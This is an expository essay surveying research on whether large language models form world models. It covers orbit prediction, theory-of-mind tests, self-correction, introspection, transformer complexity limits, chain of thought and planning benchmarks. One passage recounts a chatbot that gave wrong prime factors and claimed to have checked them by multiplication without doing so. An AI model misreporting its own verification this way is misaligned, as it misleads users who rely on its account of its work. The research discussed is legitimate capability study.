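Kepler could describe a planet's path, and Newton later explained it by a force that also governs falling objects and the tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would take the same step from prediction to understanding.

The network predicted orbits very accurately. The researchers then trained it a little further on a small set of examples in which the right output was the force on the planet. With so few examples, a network has to rely on what it has already learned. If it had learned something like Newton's mechanics, its answers should have followed his law of gravity, in which the force falls with the square of the distance. Instead, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that the formula that best fitted its answers was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton*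 (2026) notes that the failure occurred even with training sets of 20 billion tokens and that its cause was still unclear.

Unlike chatbots, these were small networks trained on orbits, and a network can predict an orbit from its shape without representing the force. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team asked whether models have progressed from prediction to world models, not whether they are capable of it. The study is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a world model, but much weaker evidence that language models cannot learn mechanics, especially as their training text contains Newton's law in words and formulas.

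### Special cases and patchworks

Goertzel argues that LLMs model the real world less well than toy worlds, because the real world has many more parts and text only partly covers the relationships between them. He calls the resulting models "not-quite-cross-consistent patchworks of fragmentary representations". He admits that people also have inconsistent ideas, but thinks ChatGPT has them in many cases where people form a full model. This is the basis for his claim that LLMs store knowledge as a huge collection of special cases.

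One of Goertzel's examples involves ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. ChatGPT could draw a large H out of smaller Hs, but when a user asked it to identify a letter and a word drawn this way, it got both wrong. Goertzel takes this as a sign that it could draw by rote without understanding. That may be right, but the task is unfair to a system that receives text as one long sequence. Characters that are vertically adjacent on the screen can be dozens of characters apart in the input, and the program may have merged some characters into a single token.

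StepGame, a test of spatial reasoning, avoids this problem because its questions are in words. An invented example is "If a lamp is to the left of a chair and the chair is above a rug, where is the lamp relative to the rug?" ChatGPT got fewer than half of the StepGame questions right. Goertzel also quotes the physicist Matt Hodgson, who found that GPT-3.5 could reliably explain well-known physics but failed at detailed calculations for a particular case. It often described correctly how to use an equation and then used it wrongly. A patchwork would explain this, since the explanation and the calculation could come from unconnected pieces.

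Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about seating three people in three seats to test whether chatbots were consistent. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues determined where everyone sat. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it often accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score was only 21%. The Manhattan results are a reason to interpret this score cautiously, because a network that had a good map but sometimes used it badly also scored low.

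All of these tests examine only answers. To find out whether an LLM stores special cases, researchers have to trace how it produces an answer. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a second network that imitates the original but is easier to interpret, because its active parts, or features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Then they traced which features influenced which others.

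When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first, then combined with features for the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This shows that the model combined two facts through an intermediate step, which a store of whole questions and answers would not do. The tracing also found a shortcut leading more directly from Dallas to Austin, so here too the model had both a general method and a special case.

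For 36 + 59, researchers found that one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out the last digit from 6 and 9, which together gave 95. Some of the same features were active in different texts that needed the same addition, such as a citation where the model had to predict a year. This method differs from the one children learn at school, but it works for many sums that the model has never processed.

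Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a related conclusion about other models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and make certain answers more likely. For 27 + 35, one neuron might favour answers between 55 and 70 and another answers that end in 2. Each rule is crude, but only 62 fits both. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics". Similar rules in GPT-4 could also help explain its trouble with base 9, where rules about the last digit in ordinary arithmetic give the wrong answer.

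These studies support Goertzel's word "patchwork" better than his phrase about special cases. The pieces inside the models are more general than stored examples, and the models can combine them to answer new questions, but nothing ensures that the pieces agree. A patchwork would also fit the finding that models sometimes recall a fact in one direction only. But the evidence is limited. Anthropic's researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their readable network can differ from the original. Nikankin's study covers arithmetic, and models may represent families, kitchens or governments differently.

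### Whether text is enough

Grounding is the connection between words and what they refer to. Even a perfectly coherent model of the world could lack this connection. A child learns the word *wet* while splashing in water, whereas an LLM of 2023 had only other words to learn it from.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a well-known version of the argument that text is not enough in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering as one of them. It manages small talk well. But when the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus gives a useless answer because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

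Othello-GPT is a partial reply. It received only the names of squares and still reconstructed the board, because the order of the moves contains traces of the board's structure. Human writing contains far more traces of the world, including many descriptions of bears and sticks. Thorbecke concludes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that LLMs have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected". But structure alone does not determine what the words refer to. An Othello board turned upside down has the same legal games, so no list of moves could reveal which way up the real board was. Whether that matters depends on the task. A model can play perfectly without knowing the board's orientation, but a robot has to know it to place the discs correctly.

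Goertzel thinks linking an LLM to a database of facts grounds its words only weakly, unless the database reflects the experience of a system that acts in the world.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun similarly argues that children learn how the physical world works from visual input that text cannot replace. According to the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, he estimates that a typical LLM trains on 20 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. He compares this with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Vision delivers about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes, nearly twice as much as the LLM's text.

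The total depends heavily on the estimate for vision. In a post on X in March 2024, LeCun assumed 20 megabytes a second for vision and less text, and concluded that a four-year-old had seen 50 times as much data as the biggest LLMs. The more recent figures reduce the child's advantage to a factor of two, which is well within the uncertainty of such estimates.

Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn. Most of what a child sees barely changes from one moment to the next, yet an hour of looking at a ceiling counts as 7.2 gigabytes. Text repeats itself too, but a sentence such as "water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" summarizes observations few children will make. Comparing by reading time gives the opposite impression. Twenty trillion tokens are roughly 15 trillion words, which would take a person over 100,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break.

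A more serious objection is that people born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop ordinary human intelligence. Thorbecke notes that Helen Keller, the American writer who was deaf and blind, still comes up in debates about AI as evidence for the power of language. But Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and she learned her first words by touch, as her teacher spelled them into her hand. Her life shows that intelligence does not require a huge flow of visual data, but it doesn't show that language is enough without a body.

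Companies could easily overcome a shortage of video data. YouTube has long said that people upload about 500 hours of video to the site every minute, so 16,000 hours is about half an hour of uploads. But video doesn't give a learner the chance to act, which a child has. A child who pushes a cup off a table finds out what her own push did, whereas someone who only watches has to work out which events caused which. LeCun's stronger point is therefore about the kind of data, and the kind of learning he wants to build on it, rather than the amount.

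### Beyond text in 2026

By 2026 the leading chatbots accepted images as well as text, and some also accepted sound and video. A common method cuts an image into small patches and turns each into a vector, which the transformer processes alongside the vectors for words, so developers could add vision while keeping the LLM's basic design. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 on vision and hearing, though its vision was still well below that of an educated adult.

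Images give words something to refer to, but a stored picture doesn't change when the model makes a mistake. The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to what Goertzel had in mind, because the player has to act to find out how the game works. With the harness that Zeng and colleagues built, models wrote programs to describe these games. These programs are world models in the full sense, since anyone can read them, the models use them to plan, and they predict the results of moves that nobody has made yet. GPT-6 Astra's results in September 2026 suggest that a leading LLM can learn much of this kind of structure even when it isn't told to write a program.

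Such games are much simpler than a kitchen, so part of Goertzel's objection to toy worlds still applies. He also objected that the training data had already covered nearly every relationship, but this point does not apply, because the models had to learn the rules of each unseen game by playing it.

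## Theory of mind and self-knowledge

A model of a world that contains people has to include their beliefs, because people act on what they believe even when it is wrong. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out other people's beliefs, desires and intentions and use them to predict behaviour. Goertzel judged that the chatbots of 2023 had very little of it and that they also lacked self-knowledge, such as knowing which problems they could not solve.

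### The bag of popcorn

Psychologists often test theory of mind with false-belief tasks, which they devised in the 1980s for young children. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. She reads the label. The child has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag, and the right answer is chocolate. A child who answers "popcorn" has mistaken their own knowledge for Sam's. In another task, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. The right answer is that John will look for the cat in the basket.

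Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave language models 40 tasks of these two kinds. In the version that Goertzel quotes, GPT-3.5 solved 92% of them, about as many as nine-year-olds. Goertzel objected that the internet has many simple false-belief puzzles, so a new one tends to resemble several old ones. One of the successes Goertzel cites is doubtful, because GPT-3.5 completed "She is disappointed that she has found this bag. She loves eating" with "chocolate", but someone who loves chocolate and expects to find it has no reason to be disappointed. Kosinski's own prompt had "delighted" instead of "disappointed".

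The results were much lower in the journal version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 75%, about as many as six-year-olds. Kosinski had revised the stories after reviewers' comments, which lowered GPT-3.5's score from 90% to 60%. He had also added three control versions of each story in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks inside the bag, and made reversed copies of all four versions, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve one task.

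This scoring exaggerates the difference between the models. A model that answers each prompt correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, solves only 19% of the tasks, while one that does so 98% of the time solves 72%. GPT-3.5 could therefore have answered most prompts correctly. The scoring was also stricter than is usual in studies of children, so the comparison with six-year-olds, if anything, understates GPT-4's ability.

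### Small changes to the story

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had meanwhile changed Kosinski's stories in ways that should not confuse anyone with a theory of mind. In one version the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate. It gave the same answer when Sam could not read, when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn, and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, it gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although Mark had moved it to the box.

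GPT-3.5 did not get every transparent-bag prompt wrong. When the prompt said that Sam was delighted with the bag and asked what she loves eating, the model assigned 58% to popcorn and 36% to chocolate. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported the opposite, and he traced the difference to an extra space before one of the sentences.

*Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022) used a larger test called ToMi, in which a program generates stories about people moving objects and adds distracting sentences. In a March 2023 update, GPT-4 got 59% of the questions about characters' mental states right and a version of GPT-3.5 got 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Goertzel, who quotes a summary by Sap and colleagues that gives GPT-4's score as 60%, considers the result more reliable than Kosinski's, partly because the questions on such tests are generally kept off the internet.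 But the program that generates ToMi was public. GPT-4 can also score higher on ToMi, and got 93% in *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (2023). Sap and colleagues had asked for only the letter of the correct answer, so GPT-4 could not reason in writing.

### Irony and ugly curtains

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with groups of about 50 people on a wider set of tests. The tests included new items to reduce the risk that the models had memorised the answers. All three models scored nearly perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 also did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories that involve misdirection.

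GPT-4 did worse than people only on the test for faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. GPT-4 identified that the remark would hurt Jill. But when asked if Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't say, which is literally true, though the test counts only "no" as correct. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every story right. The researchers suggest that training against hallucination had made it less likely to commit to an answer.

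Llama 2 scored higher than both people and GPT-4 on the original faux pas test, but only because the correct answer to the question about the speaker's knowledge was always "no". In new stories, some of which implied that the speaker did know, people and GPT-4 adjusted their answers, but Llama 2 did not. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, even when there was none. It therefore seemed to lack the ability the test was meant to measure.

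### What a failure shows

Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 5 × 5 and a hundred similar problems correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we should conclude that it has not learned to multiply. Kosinski replies that Ullman altered only two of the 40 stories, which cannot show how often a model fails. He adds that GPT-3.5 may have failed on the transparent bag because it did not understand transparency, which is a gap in its knowledge of materials rather than of minds.

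Strachan and colleagues then gave Ullman's altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. These people have a theory of mind, so a wrong answer to an altered puzzle doesn't prove that a model lacks one. People may have skimmed the stories and answered the familiar version, and a model may do something similar.

But the same wrong answer can have different causes. A person who misreads a story usually sees the mistake on rereading it, and an extra space wouldn't change their answer. Kosinski's point about transparency also doesn't apply to the story in which Sam fills the bag herself. Ullman's results are good evidence that GPT-3.5 relied heavily on the usual form of these puzzles, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 did, since it passed Kosinski's controls for the popcorn story, including one in which a cousin tells Sam what is in the bag.

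Passing the tests is also hard to interpret. Ullman thinks that a false-belief task can be valid for children and still prove little about a machine, because we have other reasons to think that children's minds work like ours. Strachan and colleagues point out that people find these stories hard because they have to set aside their own view of where the object is. An LLM has no physical viewpoint to set aside, so it may not face this difficulty. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend following animal researchers, who try to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations before they credit an animal with theory of mind.

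### From belief to action

A theory of mind should help a person or a model decide what to do. *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* turned the ToMi stories into choices, such as which character would benefit from a piece of information. GPT-4's score fell from 93% on the original questions to 50% on the choices, while people scored 90%.

In *SimpleToM* (2024), Yuling Gu and colleagues found a similar gap with everyday stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, but the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered that characters like Mary didn't know about the problem, yet it correctly predicted what they would do in only 49.5% of cases. When the prompt included the model's earlier answer about what the character knew and an instruction to reason about mental states, its accuracy rose to 93.5%. GPT-4o could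 evidently use a character's knowledge to predict behaviour, but often didn't without this help.

Reasoning models did not fully close the gap. In a 2025 study by Jared Moore and colleagues, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, players had to persuade someone to change a choice by revealing the right facts. OpenAI's o1-preview did better than people when players were told the person's preferences, but people succeeded 11 percentage points more often when players had to find out the preferences first. The researchers suggest this is because people knew to ask about them.

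*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o uses the same understanding of minds in different settings. In one setting, a character who likes or dislikes certain fruit can open a box beside him or a basket 50 steps away. In the other, a character who likes or dislikes certain film genres chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. The two problems have the same logical structure, but GPT-4o's predictions in one had a correlation of only 0.48 with its predictions in the other. Its inferences about the character's beliefs matched fairly well across the settings, with a correlation of 0.78, but its inferences about his desires hardly matched, at 0.18.

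People might not match perfectly either, since a long wait may put them off more than a short walk. The study also used GPT-4o's immediate answers, without written reasoning, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. Still, this is a better test than more false-belief stories, because a model can't pass it by recognising a familiar puzzle. GPT-4o predicted behaviour plausibly in each setting, which is what most earlier tests measured, but apparently not from one consistent theory.

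### Wrong factors, confidently given

Goertzel's example of missing self-knowledge is a chatbot that kept giving wrong factorisations and never concluded that it could not factor. In one exchange, it broke a 16-digit number into supposed prime factors and added that multiplying them would give the original number, but their product is about 2% too large. It described the check as if it had succeeded, but had not carried it out.

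Work on calibration shows that models have some information about how reliable their factual answers are, but it is harder for them to use it to find and fix mistakes in reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had a model answer a question, look for problems in its answer and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89% after two. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When asked to find problems, the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

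Earlier studies had reported that self-correction worked, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The model could often fix wrong answers when they were picked out for it, but it couldn't reliably identify them itself, which fits Goertzel's example.

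Developers then trained models to correct themselves better. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with a model whose accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers. After training that rewarded successful corrections, accuracy rose from 60% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model from January 2025, mainly by rewarding correct final answers, and the model increasingly revisited its earlier steps as training progressed.

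Writing "wait" can help a model correct a mistake, but it doesn't necessarily mean the model has found one. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. Models without reasoning training often corrected the user's error but missed their own. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by about 89% without changing the weights.

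### Looking inward

A model can correct an answer just by checking its text. Introspection, as researchers test it, means reporting something about its own internal processing that it could not have worked out from the text alone. Models' explanations of their own methods are poor evidence of introspection. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, but their tracing had found a different method.

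Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He compared a model's internal numbers on text in capital letters with those on ordinary text to get a vector for something like "capitals". He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its processing, added the vector in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting.

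With the best choice of layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no insertion, it never reported an inserted thought. An inserted concept makes related words more likely, so the model might write one of them and infer the insertion from its own text. To rule this out, Lindsey counted only answers in which the model reported a thought before naming the concept. The insertion might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question, but it did not increase yes answers to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

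In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he also inserted the concept of bread into its processing of the earlier text, it more often said the word was intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model must have used some trace of its earlier internal state.

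These results show that models have some access to their own states, but not much. Opus 4.1 detected only about 20% of the inserted concepts, even under the best conditions. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), by Ely Hahami and colleagues, found the same rate in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but its performance collapsed when they changed the form of the question. The small model was better at judging how strongly they had inserted a concept, with up to 70% accuracy when guessing would give 25%. Human introspection is limited too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings and said they had chosen it for its quality.

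### Whether the architecture has to change

Goertzel holds that overcoming these limits would require major changes to the architecture. For self-correction, the evidence is now mostly against him. Kumar and colleagues changed what training rewarded, without changing the network's design, and revision then improved the model's answers instead of making them worse. Gu and colleagues got GPT-4o to connect beliefs with actions by changing only the prompts. A chatbot that can run code can also detect errors in its proposed factors by multiplying them.

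He has a stronger case on whether a model has one consistent understanding of minds, including its own. Higher scores on false-belief stories don't settle that, and the introspection experiments found an ability that works only sometimes. But none of these studies compared a transformer with a different architecture under the same training, so they can't show that the transformer is the cause. One part of self-knowledge, remembering past failures, does require something the chatbots of 2023 lacked. Their weights were frozen and they had no lasting memory, so a chatbot that failed to factor ten numbers started the next conversation with no record of it, whereas a person would remember the next day.

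## Multi-step reasoning

The 16-digit number that ChatGPT failed to factor came from an earlier mistake in the same conversation. The user had asked it to multiply 598,384,893,993 by 9,499,944. The exact answer is 5,684,622,983,379,436,392, but ChatGPT gave 5,683,836,626,346,792, which is about a thousand times too small. Goertzel nevertheless says answers like this are relatively close in magnitude to the right ones, and that ChatGPT is good at estimating but mistakes its estimates for precise calculations.

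ChatGPT got the first three digits and the last two right. These are the easiest digits to work out. The first three follow from 5.98 × 9.5, which is about 56.8, and the last two from 93 × 44 = 4,092. The answer went wrong in the middle, where each digit depends on many digits of both numbers and on everything carried from the right.

Nouha Dziri and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a systematic study, *Faith and Fate*. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. Its wrong answers often had the right first and last digits. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but still failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every intermediate step. The researchers concluded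 that the models were matching fragments of familiar calculations instead of applying a general procedure. This is good support, at least in arithmetic, for Goertzel's view that LLMs store special cases.

Goertzel adds that a human-like mind that had learned the procedure would rarely make elementary mistakes with it in an exam. But a person would work on paper, whereas ChatGPT wrote down no intermediate results. Long multiplication of these two numbers takes 84 single-digit products, plus the additions, and hardly anyone could do it mentally.

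Another of Goertzel's examples needs very little calculation. The logician Selmer Bringsjord asked GPT-4 for an integer *n* that makes this statement true: "if n is prime, then every positive integer is prime". The second half is false, and logicians count such a statement as true only when its first half is false too, so any integer that isn't prime works, such as 4. GPT-4 failed, although it could produce the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes, which is harder but appears all over the internet. By September 2023, GPT-4 with a tool for running code answered Bringsjord's question correctly.

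### What a network can compute in one pass

A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so a longer problem gives it more positions to process in parallel but no more sequential steps. Theorists have tried to work out which problems this limit prevents transformers from solving.

The strictest limits in Michael Hahn's 2020 paper apply to transformers with "hard" attention, in which each position takes information only from the position that best matches its query. Such a transformer cannot tell whether most of the bits in a long string are ones. Real transformers take weighted averages, so they can solve this problem easily by weighting every bit equally, which gives the share of ones. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal therefore called such restrictions unrealistic and looked for a limit that holds for ordinary attention. They assumed only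 that the precision of the network's numbers grows slowly, with the logarithm of the input length.

They proved that any problem such a network can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that could be solved by an office of clerks sitting in a fixed number of rows. Each clerk receives yes-or-no answers from earlier rows, counts the yeses, and passes on a yes if the count reaches a set number. The office can add clerks for longer problems, as long as their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, but it can't add rows.

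Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a long list gives the two cups that swap places at each step. The obvious method is to follow the ball through each swap in turn, which takes as many steps as there are swaps. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this for lists of every length if it must answer immediately. On similar assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately cannot solve every system of linear equations, determine whether a chain of one-way links leads from one point in a network to another, or solve planning problems in general.

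Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallel processing that made transformers practical to train. Computations that run all at once can't include long sequences of steps that each depend on the last. They suggest that any equally parallel design will have a similar weakness. If they are right, replacing the transformer with another network that trains as efficiently would not help.

Later papers have strengthened the result. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to numbers far more precise than any practical system uses. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a version for standard attention as evidence that a transformer can't directly determine whether two points in a network are connected.

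The theorem is weaker evidence against chatbots than it sounds. It applies to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs but doesn't specify a length, so a large network might follow hundreds of swaps without trouble. It also doesn't explain Goertzel's example, multiplying two whole numbers. Theorists have known since the 1980s that this problem is in TC⁰. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a transformer multiplying in one pass if it has the right weights, which GPT-4's training had not produced.

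### Writing out the steps

Merrill and Sabharwal's limit does not apply once a model can use its own output as input, as it does when it writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning before the answer. In the cup problem, the model can write the ball's position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so a single pass can easily compute it, and a thousand swaps take about a thousand short entries.

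Jason Wei and colleagues at Google popularised the method in 2022. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt, and the model then wrote out steps of its own. This change alone raised the score of Google's largest model on a set of school word problems from about 18% to about 57%.

Guhao Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought lets a transformer solve an arithmetic problem that it probably couldn't solve otherwise. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much a chain of a given length adds to what a transformer can compute. The table shows their results for an input of *n* tokens, except for the last row, which comes from a later survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

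| Length of the chain | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Little more, if anything |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, such as following the five cups |
| Proportional to *n*² | Also whether one-way links connect two points |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of *n* |
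| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

The proof treats each token as one step of a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Attention lets the transformer find what it last wrote at a given place on the tape. The construction needs a slight change to the usual transformer but no extra layers.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but don't establish that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that the longer chains probably require too much computation to run on a large model. Factoring remains difficult in any case, because the steps required by every known method for ordinary computers grow faster than any fixed power of the number's length.

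Goertzel also cites Dale Schuurmans, who gave an LLM unlimited computing power by a different method. In his 2023 construction, a surrounding program stores text, fetches the next instruction for the LLM and saves what the LLM returns. He showed that with this program, Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, could imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, without any change to its weights. The machine he chose has only 15 states and two symbols, so a table with 30 entries could do the LLM's part of the work. The proof establishes that an LLM with external memory has no absolute computing limit, but it doesn't show that the LLM reasons well.

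Goertzel accepts most of this. He calls the connection between the theoretical limits and the chatbots' practical failures "fairly indirect", and an external scratchpad a fairly elementary way around the limits. His stronger objection is that the models used their steps poorly. He quotes a 2022 study of GPT-3 by Abulhair Saparov and He He, which found that the model usually made valid single deductions but went wrong when several were possible, because it did not explore the options systematically. Goertzel thought the same was roughly true of GPT-4.

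Reasoning models address this weakness through training. Typically, the model writes many chains for the same problem, and a program checks which ones end in the right answer. Reinforcement learning then changes the weights to make the successful chains more likely. Because the reward depends on the final answer rather than on resemblance to published text, the model can learn habits that are rare in such text, such as abandoning an approach halfway through and trying another.

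### How errors multiply

A long chain of reasoning helps only if its steps are right. In Goertzel's example, ChatGPT had to find a number *n* whose least common multiple with 18 is 180 and whose greatest common divisor with 45 is 15. (The answer is 60.) ChatGPT chose a sensible method and wrote a correct first equation, but then concluded that the greatest common divisor of *n* and 18 is 5, although 5 does not divide 18. One false step like this makes everything after it worthless, or as Goertzel puts it, "bullshit compounds multiplicatively". LeCun had made a similar argument in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

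The arithmetic is simple. If each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a chain of $n$ steps is entirely right with probability $p^n$. At 99% accuracy, someone doing the 84 products in Goertzel's multiplication would get all of them right only 43% of the time. The length at which the chance of success falls to one half is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This gives about 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and 693 steps when it is 99.9%.

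Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same formula supports a more optimistic conclusion. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of short questions, but it makes the chain of steps a model can complete ten times longer. A model can therefore seem to have stopped improving while the length of the tasks it can complete is still growing fast.

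Both conclusions rely on a formula that assumes accuracy stays constant throughout the task and any error ruins the result. These assumptions may be false. If a model makes a mistake in 1% of steps but corrects 90% of its mistakes, its effective accuracy is 99.9% per step, and its chance of success falls to 50% at 693 steps rather than 69.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant from turn to turn, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free run fall below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn,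 that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own mistakes. The researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with versions that contained a chosen share of errors, and the more errors there were, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct, but they too got worse when it contained mistakes. We would expect this from next-token prediction, because a wrong answer is a likely continuation of a text full of wrong answers. The formula therefore overestimated how well these models would perform.

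The Qwen3 reasoning models did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had made the models less likely to continue a pattern, or that each turn started afresh because the system deleted the reasoning from previous turns.

In another version of the task, the user named many words at once, and the researchers measured the largest number of words a model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5 was equally accurate at every step, it made about one fatal error in every 10,000 steps.

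Research has harder steps than adding up numbers, and nobody supplies the plan. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long practical work. Even so, the results undermine the claim that compounding errors must defeat any system that writes one token at a time, because the error rate per step fell far enough in two years to allow chains of thousands of steps.

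### Blocks, disks and boats

Planning is a harder test because the model has to choose the steps as well as carry them out. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues have tested LLMs on Blocksworld, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. An ordinary planning program solves such problems in a fraction of a second, but GPT-4 solved about a third of them. When the researchers replaced the words in the problems with unrelated ones but kept the logic, GPT-4 solved fewer than 5%, which suggests that it had relied heavily on familiar descriptions of blocks.

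In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Kambhampati repeated the tests with the reasoning model o1-preview. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The gap was still large, but no earlier LLM had come near that score on the disguised problems. The model solved only about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. It also identified only 27% of unsolvable problems as unsolvable, and often produced an impossible plan instead.

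*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apple, made the strongest case that reasoning models share the old limits. It tested them on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

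The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium puzzles the reasoning models did better, and on large ones both kinds failed completely. On the Tower of Hanoi, performance collapsed at around eight disks. Just before the collapse, the reasoning models began to write less, though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution algorithm hardly helped.

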